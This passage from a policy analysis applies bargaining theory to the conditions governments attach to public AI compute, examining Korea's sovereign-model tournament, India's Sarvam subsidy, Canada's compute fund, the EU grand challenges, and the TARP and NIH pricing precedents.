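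This can make a worse alternative more useful. Suppose renting by the month is worth only $4 million because short-term prices are high, while the exclusive contract is worth $6 million. A developer that rents gets $4 million plus half of the remaining $16 million, or $12 million. A developer with the contract offer gets half of the full $20 million, or $10 million. A company preparing for talks with a ministry may therefore want to rent some chips first, even at a poor price.

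The advantage is smaller for a developer that needs compute for only one model. Wickelgren contrasts a contract to deliver coal every month, where the two sides are in the same position after each delivery, with a duty to replace a farm's topsoil, where each load leaves less to bargain over. A company that does research continuously is like the coal supplier. One training a single model on rented chips needs less from the state each week, and by the end it needs nothing. It can still finish the model without the state, but the joint gain shrinks as it does so, and its position is closer to that of a developer with an outside option.

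An alternative that the developer can use only after the talks end may also count if the talks could collapse for reasons neither side controls. An election or a budget cut might close the programme, for example. The survey by Binmore and colleagues gives a formula for the disagreement payoff in such cases:

chance of collapse × payoff after collapse ÷ (chance of collapse + loss rate from delay)

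If there is a 3% chance of collapse each month, both sides lose 1% a month from delay, and the developer's alternative is worth $6 million, its disagreement payoff is $4.5 million. The developer then gets $12.25 million, much closer to $13 million than to $10 million. A ministry whose programme might not survive the next budget is in a weaker position than one with secure funding, even if both offer the same machines.

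A developer living on its savings may do worse than the simple principle suggests. Barth, in *Disagreement Points in Wage Bargaining*, models workers whose income falls as a strike goes on. Their wage in the model is a weighted average of the standard bargaining result and their outside option, even when that option is too poor to take. By the same reasoning, a start-up with dwindling savings and an alternative worth $6 million would get between $6 million and $10 million.

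The order of events matters too. The outside-option principle assumes that a bargainer hears one more offer before leaving. If a developer can instead make a demand and sign elsewhere as soon as the state refuses, the theory allows several outcomes, and the survey reports that the other side believes the threat in only some of them. A cloud company's offer that expires at midnight could therefore help a developer even if it is worth less than $10 million. The survey also notes that the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used a different model and reached very different conclusions about outside options, so the principle is a good starting point for officials but may not always hold.

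### What a refusal costs the state

The calculations so far set the state's payoff without a deal at zero. The actual payoff may be higher or lower, and the distinction between disagreement payoffs and outside options applies to the state as well.

Leaving machines idle during the talks weakens the state's bargaining position. If someone else would have used them, leaving 4,000 H100s idle for a month wastes about 2.9 million GPU-hours, worth $8 million at the October market price. Suppose power bills and public criticism give the state a disagreement payoff of minus $4 million, while the developer's is zero. Nash's formula then gives the developer $12 million and the state $8 million. If scientists could use the machines until a deal was reached, and their work was worth $4 million, the state would get $12 million and the developer $8 million. A ministry can improve its position by lining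 up short jobs that it can quickly stop, though the idle GPUs in India's scheme suggest that this isn't always easy.

Giving the machines to another company for a year is an outside option because doing so ends the talks. If that option were worth $8 million to the state, it would not change an even split. If it were worth $13 million, the first developer would have to accept conditions costing $13 million or lose the machines.

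A state may also need a national developer for political reasons, for instance because a minister has promised voters a model in their own language. Suppose the promise makes a deal worth an extra $10 million to the government, which raises the joint gain to $30 million. An even split gives each side $15 million. The state already gets $10 million from keeping the promise, so it can obtain only $5 million in conditions, instead of the $10 million it could have obtained without the promise. The promise weakens the state's bargaining position even though the developer's alternatives haven't changed. A government that wants strict terms should therefore settle them before it announces who will build the model.

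A public promise can also strengthen the state's bargaining position. A minister who declares that no company will get public compute without safety tests would find it embarrassing to give way. But the company may have promised, perhaps to investors, never to let outsiders see its model. The survey describes work by the economist Vincent Crawford on bargainers who make such commitments without knowing how hard it will be to back down. Their talks can fail even when a deal would benefit both sides, and making it harder to back down doesn't necessarily reduce that risk.

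### Rival applicants and rival states

Other applicants help the state most if they compete on the conditions. Suppose two developers want the same machines. Given their other options, one would accept conditions costing up to $20 million and the other up to $14 million. If the state bargained only with the first developer, it would get about $10 million of conditions. If it can take offers from both at once, the first has to offer about $14 million to win. A rival willing to accept only $8 million of conditions would make no difference, because the state can already get $10 million.

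The state loses this advantage if it negotiates with the applicants one at a time. The second developer would bargain too, and would concede only about $7 million, half of its $14 million limit. The first developer can therefore ignore the threat to switch and still settle at $10 million. Both results come from the survey's models of one seller and two buyers. They suggest that a ministry should ask all the finalists for their best terms before it chooses a winner. A ministry that chooses a preferred company first and negotiates the audit afterwards gives up much of its bargaining power.

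With many applicants, the state's share approaches

number of applicants ÷ (number of applicants + number of allocations)

in a model where new applicants and allocations keep arriving. Nine applicants for each allocation would give the state 90% of the gain. In a single round with no newcomers, it would get nearly everything. Both versions assume that applicants can outbid one another by accepting stricter terms. If a panel chooses winners on scientific merit alone, they will improve their research proposals instead, and a long queue won't make the conditions any stricter.

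Having other applicants can occasionally hurt the state. In *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, Wickelgren considers a seller who doesn't know how much a buyer wants the good. A buyer who doesn't want it much can normally prove this by delaying. If the seller can give up and sell to someone else, delay becomes too risky for that buyer. The keenest buyers then don't always accept at once, and the seller ends up worse off. A developer that urgently needs public compute might likewise hold out for easier terms if the ministry can't tell how urgent its need is.

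Rivalry between developers can also increase the state's leverage. In the earlier example of a $10 million run, leverage was $2 million. If the machines would otherwise go to a competitor that would use them to take $1 million of the developer's profit, refusing costs the developer an additional $1 million and leverage rises to $3 million.

Competition between states reduces their leverage over developers. In the same example, a second government's offer, worth $1.5 million to the developer, cut the home state's advantage to $500,000. If the second government dropped conditions that cost the developer $500,000, the home state would have no advantage left. It could respond by dropping some of its own conditions, and both could keep dropping conditions until one no longer wanted the developer on those terms.

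The two states could avoid some of this by agreeing on minimum terms. If only the home state requires a $1 million audit, the developer leaves. If both require it, the home offer is worth $1 million to the developer and the foreign one $500,000, so the developer stays and both states keep the audit requirement. The agreement won't help if a third government refuses to join, or if the developer can buy its compute privately on much better terms.

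### The threat of regulation

A government can also make refusal less attractive by threatening to legislate. Economists have studied such threats in environmental policy, where companies sometimes agree to cut pollution without a law requiring it. In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), Segerson and Miceli asked whether these agreements help or harm environmental protection. In an earlier paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), they modelled companies that take part because they expect legislation otherwise. An agreement can be cheaper than a law because it gives companies more freedom over how to comply and can reduce administrative costs.

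The same reasoning applies to compute. Let L be what a new law would cost the developer, and let p be the amount by which refusing raises the chance of that law. Leverage becomes

(s − f)C − K + pL

For the $10 million run, a law costing $4 million and a p of 50% would raise leverage from $2 million to $4 million. If the threat were strong enough, the state might not need to offer any compute. Suppose the conditions cost $3 million. A developer offered no compute would accept them once p reached 75%. If it were offered compute worth $1 million to it after friction, a p of 50% would be enough.

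A law adds less leverage if it is likely to pass whatever the developer does. If the developer has a 50% chance of having to do the same work anyway, accepting $1 million of conditions adds only $500,000 to its expected costs, and leverage rises only to $2.5 million. The government gets the full benefit of its threat only if an agreement makes the law less likely or exempts those who sign. It also can't threaten companies with duties they already have, so outside audits make a better threat than incident reports.

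The threat is also weaker when it is aimed at a whole industry. If one start-up among hundreds refuses an audit, the chance of a law might rise by one percentage point, which adds only $40,000 to leverage in this example. Each company would like the others to accept the conditions and prevent the law. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled this problem for an industry that faces a tax if it misses a shared emissions target. They found that some companies would still take part, even though others could benefit without taking part. Among frontier developers, a single refusal could have a large effect on legislators, so the threat should work better on them than on small firms. The threat also costs the state much less than the hundreds of millions of dollars of compute it would need to offer such a company.

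But if the government is unlikely to pass a law, developers will accept only mild conditions in its place. If p is 10%, the threat of a $4 million law adds $400,000 to leverage, which wouldn't pay for a team of evaluators for four months. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that public voluntary agreements may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out a tax. An agreement can even leave the public worse off if it replaces a law that would probably have passed. If a law would be worth $10 million to the public and has a 50% chance of passing, the government shouldn't give up that chance for conditions worth $3 million.

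## How have developers responded to conditions on public compute?

South Korea, India, Canada and the European Union have all attached conditions to public compute. Many developers applied, but after the first round of Korea's programme, several large companies publicly declined to compete for a place.

### Korea's tournament

In June 2025 the Korean government announced a competition to develop AI models that Korean organisations could run without depending on a foreign company. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) reports that fifteen consortia applied and that the science ministry chose five in August. Their leaders were Naver Cloud, part of the company that runs Korea's largest web portal; the telecoms company SK Telecom; LG AI Research; NC AI, an offshoot of a games company; and the start-up Upstage. Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging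 app, applied but was not chosen. Officials would evaluate the teams every six months and remove the weakest until two were left.

Each team could ask for GPUs, data and money to recruit researchers. For the first round, the state rented about 3,000 H100s or their equivalent and lent them to LG, NC AI and Upstage. The Asia Business Daily's *Only the Top 2 Will Survive* reported a budget of 31 billion won to rent 1,000 GPUs for one team for half a year, which is about $23 million, or $5.20 per GPU-hour. If the chips were H100s, they would be worth only $12 million to a team that could rent its own at the October 2026 rate of $2.74 per GPU-hour.

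SK Telecom and Naver borrowed no chips because they were supplying the programme's GPUs. Both had won a separate tender to do so, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*, and they could not borrow any GPUs from the state until the second half of 2026. The offer therefore covered none of Naver's compute in the first round. Naver did get a share in about 30 billion won's worth of common training data, 2.8 billion won for its own data, and the chance to become an official "K-AI" company. It also earned rent on chips its competitors used.

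In return, each team had to train its model from scratch, with its own architecture and data, and keep it free of outside licences that could limit Korea's control. The teams also proposed to let other companies use their models commercially. Kan and colleagues estimate that Motif 3, which a later entrant trained under these rules, took about $15 million of compute, including experiments. For a company that would otherwise have adapted an open model for $1 million, the from-scratch rule adds about $14 million to K, which exceeds the value of six months of borrowed H100s. The rule adds nothing for a company that already planned to train its own model.

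### Why Naver and NC AI were out

The ministry had planned to remove one team after the first round but removed two, on January 15, 2026. NC AI had finished last. Naver was removed over its model's originality, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. The model's encoders, which turn images and sound into a form the main model can process, came ready-made from Qwen, a family of models by the Chinese company Alibaba. The licence allowed this, but the ministry said Naver should have reset the encoders' weights and trained them again on its own data.

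Naver said it had already developed its own encoders and could swap them in at any time. If so, it could have met the condition at little cost had it known what the condition was. Kan and colleagues argue that the government was unclear about which open-source parts teams could use and settled the question only after the teams had submitted their models. Developers have to include that kind of uncertainty in K, because a 20% chance of losing a place worth $12 million has the same expected cost as a $2.4 million duty.

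### Who wanted a second chance?

The ministry was now a team short, so it opened one place in the second round to the companies it had rejected and to newcomers. The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026) reported that within three days Naver, Kakao and NC AI had all said they were "not considering" it. Unnamed people in the industry told the newspaper that companies were reluctant because the dispute over originality had damaged the project's reputation, and that those that had already lost once had little incentive to try again. They said a new entrant would also have to catch up with three teams that had been working since the previous year, and take staff and resources away from its own plans.

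These reasons fit into one calculation. Let q be the chance of winning the place, G what winning is worth after the cost of the conditions, A the cost of competing, and r the damage from losing in public. Competing pays if

qG > A + (1 − q)r

If the place is worth $8 million to a company that has a 50% chance of winning and faces $2 million in costs, the company should compete unless another defeat would do more than $4 million of damage. The place might be worth only $3 million to a company with plenty of its own chips. With the same odds and costs, that company should stay out even if defeat would do no damage.

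Naver looks like the second kind of company. It had enough GPUs to rent some to the state, so borrowed ones were worth less to it. NC AI is harder to explain that way, since it had relied on the state's chips in the first round. It had just finished last, so it had reason to think its chances were poor, and a second failure would have been embarrassing. Kakao's refusal fits either explanation.

Naver later risked another public loss by entering a government contest to develop AI for cybersecurity, which suggests that reputation was less important in its case. The consortium it led won in September 2026, beating one led by SK Telecom, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026). The state offered up to 256 of Nvidia's B200 chips for ten months. The consortium planned to add 4,000 B200s from Naver and 256 older H200s from LG,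 so the state would supply at most about 6% of the chips.

Compute is unlikely to have been the main attraction for Naver, since access to the consortium's data and customers may have been worth far more than the GPUs. The consortium's 32 members include power companies and a financial security institute, and it planned to train on 830 terabytes of data, some of it from organisations that run critical infrastructure. The conditions may also have been lighter. The Korea Times mentions no requirement to release the models openly, and such a requirement would be odd for the model that the consortium is building for offensive work.

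A strong outside option therefore better explains Naver's choice, while poor odds and fear of another defeat better explain NC AI's. Neither company published its reasoning, so these explanations are inferences from what each company had and what it did next.

Motif Technologies, which took the open place, had far fewer resources of its own, with fewer than 30 employees and $17 million raised. An industry official had told The Financial News that chances to use high-performance GPUs with government support were extremely rare in Korea, so a company that needed them might well take part. Six months of access to the chips could be worthwhile for a small firm even if it was then eliminated.

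### What the later rounds decided

Motif got roughly that deal when the ministry removed it on August 18 and kept LG, SK Telecom and Upstage. Motif had the best benchmark scores of the four but came last with the expert reviewers and the test users. 안 (2026) reports in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지* that the gap between first and fourth place was 4 points out of 40 on benchmarks, 2.4 out of 35 from the experts and 5 out of 25 from the users.

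Kan and colleagues object that the user tests weren't blind, which may have favored famous companies, and that experts scored vague qualities such as "ecosystem impact". They also heard that reviewers feared Motif's technology might go abroad through foreign investors, which is puzzling because the rules required Motif to publish its model. They think Motif may now have to leave Korea to find money and compute. A start-up considering a similar tournament should expect judges to consider more than its model.

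It is unclear whether the developers still in the competition will get the support they were originally promised if they win. In September the ministry was reviewing whether to hold the final evaluation at all. It then decided to go ahead and expects to choose two finalists in February 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026). But its main budget is going elsewhere. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks* reported that when critics pointed to the resulting confusion, the vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, replied that the application guidelines had always let the government adjust or suspend support.

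That clause lowers the value of the original offer. Each of the five teams began with, on average, a 40% chance of reaching the last two. A team that also saw a 30% chance of the state cancelling the final prize should have counted only 28% of that prize's value when deciding whether to take part.

Korea's next offer is much larger. The government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) in a separate project to build a frontier model, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026). Most of the money would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs. The state would take equity, and participating companies would have to match its money with private funds. If the state pays a fair price for its equity, it in effect covers none of the companies' costs, since they give up equity worth as much as they receive. The offer would then appeal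 to companies that can't easily raise the money or get the chips elsewhere.

### Did India pay 40% or 100% of Sarvam's compute?

Reports disagree about the subsidy India gave Sarvam for 4,096 H100s over six months. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* cited an unnamed source who said the government was paying all compute costs for companies training foundation models, the large general models on which others build products, and that the 40% subsidy was only for other uses. But the article also put Sarvam's subsidy at ₹98.68 crore on a project cost of ₹246.71 crore (a crore is ten million), which is 40%.

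Sarvam's ₹246.71 crore project cost was almost certainly its compute bill, so the ₹98.68 crore subsidy covered 40% of that bill. Spread over Sarvam's 17.9 million GPU-hours, the project cost comes to ₹138 an hour, close to the ₹140 supplier bid that Business Standard reported for an H100. If the project cost had also included salaries and data, the subsidy could have covered all of the compute.

The unnamed source may still have been describing a real arrangement, though no published contract settles the matter. IndiaAI, the government body that ran the call for proposals, said in January 2025 that it would fund projects first through grants or compute credits and later through equity. If the state paid the other ₹148 crore in exchange for a claim on Sarvam's shares, it financed all the compute but gave away only 40% of it.

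### From subsidy to shares

Equity was part of India's terms from the start, but open release seems to have come later. Paras Chopra, the founder of the software company Wingify, publicly asked why privately funded start-ups could publish their work while Sarvam's taxpayer-subsidised models stayed closed. Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar replied that the state was getting equity for its compute and that the company had promised to build applications in the public interest. Sarvam then announced that it would release the models under permissive licences, according to Outlook Business, which linked the decision to this pressure. The head of the IndiaAI Mission also said that the models it sponsored would be publicly available.

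If Sarvam had not planned to publish, it made a concession after accepting the offer, and the state paid nothing extra for it. A developer that takes public money should therefore add to K the expected cost of demands the public may make later. Privately funded rivals don't face the same argument about taxpayers.

According to The Free Press Journal, the state's expected 1–2% stake in Sarvam, reported in June 2026, comes from compulsorily convertible debentures (loans that must turn into shares) that the company had issued to the government. The debentures were due to convert during a $300 million funding round. An official told The Economic Times that the state had to get some value in return for the mission's support.

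At the round's valuation of about $1.5 billion, the stake is worth 1.4 to 2.7 times the $11 million subsidy. Whether Sarvam paid too much depends on how much support the debentures were for:

| If the debentures were for | Amount | Stake at a $1.5 billion valuation |
|---|---|---|
| The subsidy alone | $11 million | 0.7% |
| The rest of the compute bill | $16 million | 1.1% |
| The whole compute bill | $27 million | 1.8% |

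The reported range fits the lower two rows better, which somewhat supports the idea that the state financed the whole project. But such debentures often convert at a discount, and a 30% discount would raise the first figure to 1%. If the debentures were for the subsidy alone, what the press called a subsidy was closer to an investment, and the share actually covered for Sarvam was well below 40%.

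### Many proposals but idle GPUs

India's call for proposals drew more than 500 submissions, 43 of them for large language models. The government first approved four companies: Sarvam, Gnani, GAN and Soket. Judging by those numbers, the terms did not deter many developers.

Use of the wider scheme, under which start-ups and researchers can rent GPUs at up to 40% off, looks much weaker. When Outlook Business reported Sarvam's award, the mission had disbursed about ₹112 crore in GPU subsidies. If that total included Sarvam's ₹98.68 crore, Sarvam accounted for 88% of it and all other recipients shared about ₹13 crore ($1.5 million). The scheme's first tender alone had lined up 18,693 GPUs, but in October 2026 a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now".

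Submitting a proposal takes little effort and might win a large award and public recognition. But a start-up that rents compute at 40% off still has to pay the other 60%, and many would rather adapt an existing model. The seven-day limit on leases may also have deterred start-ups that needed long runs. Price, reliability and a lack of need for training compute could each explain weak uptake, so it doesn't show that developers rejected the government's conditions.

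India's government will soon take on more of the risk that GPUs sit idle. In its latest tender, for 10,000 more GPUs, it plans to buy five years of GPU time from the winning suppliers and pass it on as applicants come forward. If the purchase covers every GPU, it comes to 438 million GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $280 million to $820 million at the example rates an official gave Business Standard (₹57 to ₹168 an hour). Once the government has committed to pay, it has more reason to relax conditions that leave GPUs unused.

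### Canada's price for using Canadian compute

The main condition in Canada's AI Compute Access Fund concerns where a company buys its compute. (The amounts here are in Canadian dollars.) After the refunds in the first call for proposals, a company pays a third of the price with a Canadian provider or half with a foreign one. These are equal when

Canadian price ÷ 3 = foreign price ÷ 2

so Canadian compute is worth choosing until it costs 1.5 times as much as foreign compute. A job that costs $1 million abroad leaves the company paying $500,000. The same job at $1.4 million in Canada leaves it paying about $467,000.

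The advantage shrinks for larger projects because ISED counts at most $5 million of eligible costs. A company with a $10 million bill would get back $2.5 million if it used a foreign provider and about $3.3 million if it used a Canadian one. After the refund, the Canadian provider costs less only if its price is less than about 8% above the foreign price. The full 1.5 ratio holds only for foreign bills of up to $3.3 million.

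Canada has since strengthened the incentive. From April 2027, companies funded under the first call can claim nothing for foreign compute, which raises the break-even ratio from 1.5 to 3. A new call, which opened in November 2026, covers up to 80% of the cost of compute from Canadian-owned providers and up to 50% from others, according to BetaKit's *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs*. The company pays the remaining 20% or 50%, so a Canadian-owned provider can charge up to 2.5 times as much as another eligible provider before it costs the company more. The definition of a Canadian provider is also stricter, because the first call included multinationals with a company and data centres in the country, while the 80% rate is only for providers that Canadians own, operate and govern (Faisal, 2026, *Canada Pours Another $700 Million Into AI Compute*).

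All these ratios assume that the company keeps the money. ISED offers a non-repayable contribution to projects with strong benefits for Canada, and a repayable one to good projects without them. It also has an intermediate, conditional form, where it may waive repayment if the company reaches milestones such as bringing its product to market or registering important intellectual property in Canada. ISED chooses the form before it makes its take-it-or-leave-it offer. If a company expects a refund of two-thirds of its costs but sees a 40% chance of having to repay it, the offer is worth about 40% of those costs on average, plus the benefit of the loan.

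### Take-up in Canada

ISED announced the first awards in May 2026, giving $66 million to 44 projects (*Government of Canada supports 44 Canadian companies using AI to transform industries*, 2026). In November it added more than $52 million for another 45 companies, bringing the total to 89 companies and over $118 million. The average award is about $1.3 million.

The minister, Evan Solomon, said the government had expected a couple of hundred companies and received "1,500 asks", according to BetaKit. That would be about 17 requests for every award so far. Some may have been brief statements of interest, which ISED requires before it invites a full application, so the number of completed applications could be much lower. The government later added $700 million to the original $300 million fund.

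The fund's first call closed on July 31, 2025, and ISED had aimed to decide within 60 to 90 business days, or by early December. It announced the first awards more than nine months after the call closed and the next group almost 16 months after. Some companies may have received their offers before the announcements, but the fund generally pays only for compute that a company buys after signing, so a company that started training while it waited risked having to pay for that compute itself.

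Every applicant needed a compute contract in place or in progress, so these companies wanted the offer even though they had private alternatives. The terms were light enough to make applying reasonable. Companies had to keep a research team in Canada, report on their spending and progress, and show how the country would benefit, but ISED claimed no rights over their intellectual property.

Canada treats Cohere, its best-known AI developer, differently. It took a $1.6 billion stake in the Toronto company on terms that the government won't disclose, according to BetaKit's *Q&A* with Solomon. That is more than 13 times what it had committed to all 89 smaller companies. A company that a government regards as a national asset can negotiate its terms instead of accepting the standard contract that small firms get.

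### Two European competitions

The EU's Large AI Grand Challenge of 2024 had four winners according to LUMI, or five according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service. They shared €1 million and 8 million hours of supercomputer time. Each winner had a year to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters, and then had to release the model under a non-commercial licence or publish its findings.

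These terms were easy because the licence covered only non-commercial use, so even a winner that released its model could still charge businesses for it. The compute was also generous for the task. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, training a 30-billion-parameter model takes about 10²³ FLOP. A quarter of the 8 million hours on the A100 chips of Leonardo, the Italian machine, would supply roughly five times that at 25% utilisation, leaving plenty for experiments and failed runs.

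The Frontier AI Grand Challenge of 2026 requires its single winner to train a model of at least 400 billion parameters, more than 13 times the earlier minimum, and to publish the weights, with no option to write a paper instead. In return, the award is worth about 12 times as much as a quarter of the 2024 hours.

The European Commission chose the EUROPA consortium, whose model is to work in all 24 official EU languages. The Italian company Domyn leads the consortium, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*. Domyn's entry shows that at least one serious developer found the openness condition acceptable, but companies that already favour open models have the most reason to enter such a contest.

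### Terms and take-up compared

| Programme | Share covered | Main conditions | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, national models | All the cost of the GPUs lent, but none for Naver and SK Telecom in the first round | Train from scratch, publish the model, survive each round | 15 consortia applied and 5 won places; Naver, Kakao and NC AI declined a second chance |
| Korea, cybersecurity | About 6% of the consortium's chips | Build models for Korean security needs | Naver's consortium beat SK Telecom's |
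| India, foundation models | 40% of Sarvam's bill, before counting equity | Milestones and equity; open release followed public pressure | Over 500 proposals, with 4 companies approved at first |
| India, general GPU access | Up to 40% | Eligible users and uses | Officials report too little demand |
| Canada | Two-thirds or half; 80% or half in the new call | Research team in Canada, reporting, preference for Canadian compute | About 1,500 requests and 89 awards |
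| EU, 2024 | Free hours, about five times what the smallest permitted model needed | At least 30 billion parameters; open non-commercial licence or published findings | 4 or 5 winners |
| EU, 2026 | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity, free for a year | At least 400 billion parameters, open weights, compliance with the AI Act | 1 winner |

The conditions that developers accepted, disputed or avoided in these programmes were about national control, openness, ownership and location, and rarely about safety. The published terms of Korea's national model project, India's call for foundation models, Canada's fund and the two European competitions contain no safety duty that clearly goes beyond existing law.

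Korea came closest, by including safety in a set of benchmarks worth 10 points out of 100. The set also covered mathematics, reasoning, long texts and reliability, so with equal weights safety would count for 2 points. A team could do badly on safety and still advance. India's published selection criteria did not mention safety. ISED's *Application Guide* asks Canadian companies to assess their project's risks and describe any human review that would catch mistakes, which a company could write up in a few days. The 2026 European winner must follow the AI Act, as must anyone selling such a model in Europe. Individual contracts may contain stricter terms that governments haven't published.

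Developers' enthusiasm for these programmes is therefore weak evidence that they would accept outside audits or delayed releases. A company that buys from a Canadian cloud to get a two-thirds refund might refuse the same refund if it had to let evaluators see an unreleased model.

These figures also don't show why other firms never applied. Some were ineligible, such as Canadian companies with 500 or more employees. Others may have had cheaper compute, expected to lose, disliked the conditions or never heard of the programme. The absence of the largest American developers is the least informative, since none of these offers would have covered much of a frontier training run. The award figures leave out companies that won and then turned down the contract.

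Canada could learn more than most countries about why companies drop out, because its applicants submit a statement of interest before they see the full application. ISED could ask the eligible companies that stopped at that point whether they did so because of the paperwork, the wait, the repayment terms or the rules on where to buy compute.

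## What do other subsidies with conditions show?

Governments have attached so few safety terms to public compute that their AI programmes provide no evidence of how companies respond to demanding ones. Three older American programmes had more demanding conditions. Banks that took rescue money after 2008 had to limit executive pay. Companies that did research with the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had to accept a clause about drug prices. Chipmakers that wanted help building factories had to share unexpected profits, plan childcare and limit their expansion in China. Many of these companies could have managed without the government, so they had to decide whether its support was worth the conditions.

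### Why banks gave rescue money back

During the financial crisis, the US Treasury bought shares in banks through the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). The rules limited bonuses for certain executives to a third of their pay and included clawbacks, which make executives return money they have already received, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *Executive Compensation Restrictions in the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2011). Congress tightened the limits in February 2009, after many banks had signed up, but a bank could escape them by repaying the Treasury.

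Bayazitova and Shivdasani (2012), in *Assessing TARP*, found that strong banks stayed out of the programme, and that worries about executive pay led some banks to refuse the money and others to leave. Wilson and Wu (2012), in *Escaping TARP*, studied early exits in 2009 and found that banks that had paid their chief executives highly in 2008 were significantly more likely to leave early. But larger banks also tended to leave early, as did those with better results, more capital and fewer bad loans, and those that had raised private capital that year.

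It is hard to separate how much the pay limits and the banks' improving health each contributed to repayment, because each strengthens the other's effect. Suppose a bank takes $1 billion from the Treasury at 5% a year when private investors would charge 9%. Private money would cost the bank $90 million a year (C), so the Treasury's money saves it $40 million, or 44% of C. If the pay limits cost the bank $15 million a year, the threshold share is 17% of C, and the bank accepts. A year later, investors trust the bank more and would charge only 6%. C has fallen to $60 million, and the Treasury's money now saves the bank $10 million, or 17% of C. The pay limits still cost $15 million, so the threshold share has risen to 25%, and the bank repays.

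Without the pay limits, this bank would have kept the money, because 5% is cheaper than 6%. It would also have kept the money if its health hadn't improved and it still faced a rate of 9%, however much it paid its chief executive. To isolate the effect of the limits, a study would need to compare banks that could raise private money on the same terms but paid their executives differently.

The effect of pay limits is hard to separate from the effect of bank size, because large banks usually pay their chief executives more and find it easier to raise private capital. Calomiris and Khan (2015), in *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions*, also note that officials pressured the largest banks to take part. A bank that never wanted the money would leave as soon as it could, even if its executives didn't mind the limits. The evidence therefore supports the claim that pay limits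 sped up some exits, but it doesn't show how many banks would have stayed without them.

Carter studied the banks that turned the money down and found, Boston College reported, that they lent just as much afterwards as those that accepted, and their capital was just as strong. Carter cautioned that nobody knew exactly why they had refused, though some prominent bankers had called the pay limits onerous. If the limits deterred banks that had little need of the money, the Treasury avoided supporting them.

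### Who bears the cost of a condition?

A different TARP condition gives cleaner evidence. If a bank missed six dividend payments to the Treasury, the government could appoint directors to its board. *The Carrot and the Stick* (2024) found a sharp break at five missed payments. A bank's finances don't suddenly improve after its fifth missed payment, so the most likely explanation is that banks found the money for the next payment to keep the government's directors out.

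Yet after the Treasury appointed directors to banks, those banks performed better and paid their chief executives less. The appointments may not have caused the improvement, but the pattern suggests that managers were avoiding something that would have been good for their banks. The pay limits also set managers' interests against shareholders', because they cost executives more than shareholders. Carter also found that executives left more often at banks that had taken the money.

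K in the acceptance test is therefore the burden on whoever decides, which may differ from the burden on the company. Suppose an AI developer would gain $2 million by accepting public compute, but its founder would have to defend her safety decisions to outside evaluators. She might refuse an offer that her investors would accept. A ministry that suspects this could present the offer to the company's board as well as the founder.

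Bayazitova and Shivdasani also found that government capital did little to reassure investors about a bank, but that the stress tests regulators later ran on the major banks did reassure them. A developer that hopes a public subsidy will win customers' trust might likewise gain more from publishing good test results than from announcing the subsidy.

The bank case is mainly evidence about s, the share covered, because it shows that an offer can lose its value after a company accepts it. A bank could then return the money and be free of the conditions, but an AI developer can't return GPU-hours it has used or withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. So a developer's chance to refuse comes mostly before it signs or between instalments.

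The Treasury had little reason to worry when healthy banks left, since they no longer needed rescuing. But if a safety condition drives away the AI developers with the best private alternatives, a government offering compute may lose the companies whose models it most wants to test.

### A pricing clause that nobody enforced

NIH has its own laboratories, and companies can work with their scientists under cooperative research and development agreements. Both sides can contribute staff and materials, but only the company can contribute money. The company can negotiate an exclusive licence for whatever NIH's scientists invent under the agreement.

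In 1989 the government added a "reasonable pricing" clause to these agreements. Two years earlier, AZT, an AIDS drug that the National Cancer Institute had helped develop, had gone on sale for $8,000 to $10,000 per patient per year, and the price angered Congress and the public. The clause called for a reasonable relationship between a product's price, the public investment in it and the public's health needs. NIH could ask a company to support its price with evidence, but the clause expressly gave NIH no power to set prices.

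Companies objected strongly to the clause. NIH (1994) held two public forums, where its panels learned that about 10 firms were unwilling to sign agreements containing it. But NIH had never enforced the clause. When it dropped the clause in April 1995, its partners had developed six products under the agreements, none with an exclusive licence, so the clause in these agreements could not have applied to any of them.

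The companies' main complaint was uncertainty, because they couldn't tell when or how the government might intervene. A rough calculation shows how a clause can deter a company even if officials never use it. Suppose a project has a 2% chance of producing a drug that earns $500 million, and the company sees a 20% chance that officials would then force a price cut costing it a fifth of that profit. The expected cost is

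2% × 20% × $100 million = $400,000

The company refuses if working with NIH is worth only $300,000 more to it than its best alternative. If the clause limited the loss to 5% of profits, the expected cost would be $100,000 and the company would sign. One panelist suggested that companies might pay significantly higher royalties for a clearer clause.

### Did fewer companies sign?

NIH's director, Harold Varmus, said the clause had driven companies away from useful collaborations without giving the public anything in return. Opponents of price conditions still cite the change in the number of agreements. According to the group Conservatives for Property Rights, agreements fell from 42 in 1989 to an average of 32 a year over the next six years, then rose to 87 in 1996 and 153 in 1997.

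Love (2021), in *The number of standard and material CRADAs executed by the NIH*, objects that NIH introduced a new kind of agreement in 1996, for sharing research materials, and that the later totals include it. Love works for Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns for cheaper medicines, but he takes his counts from NIH's own statistics. They give these yearly averages:

| Fiscal years | Standard agreements | Materials agreements | Total |
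|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–95, with the clause | 32 | None | 32 |
| 1996–2001 | 41 | 83 | 124 |
| 2002–07 | 33 | 42 | 75 |

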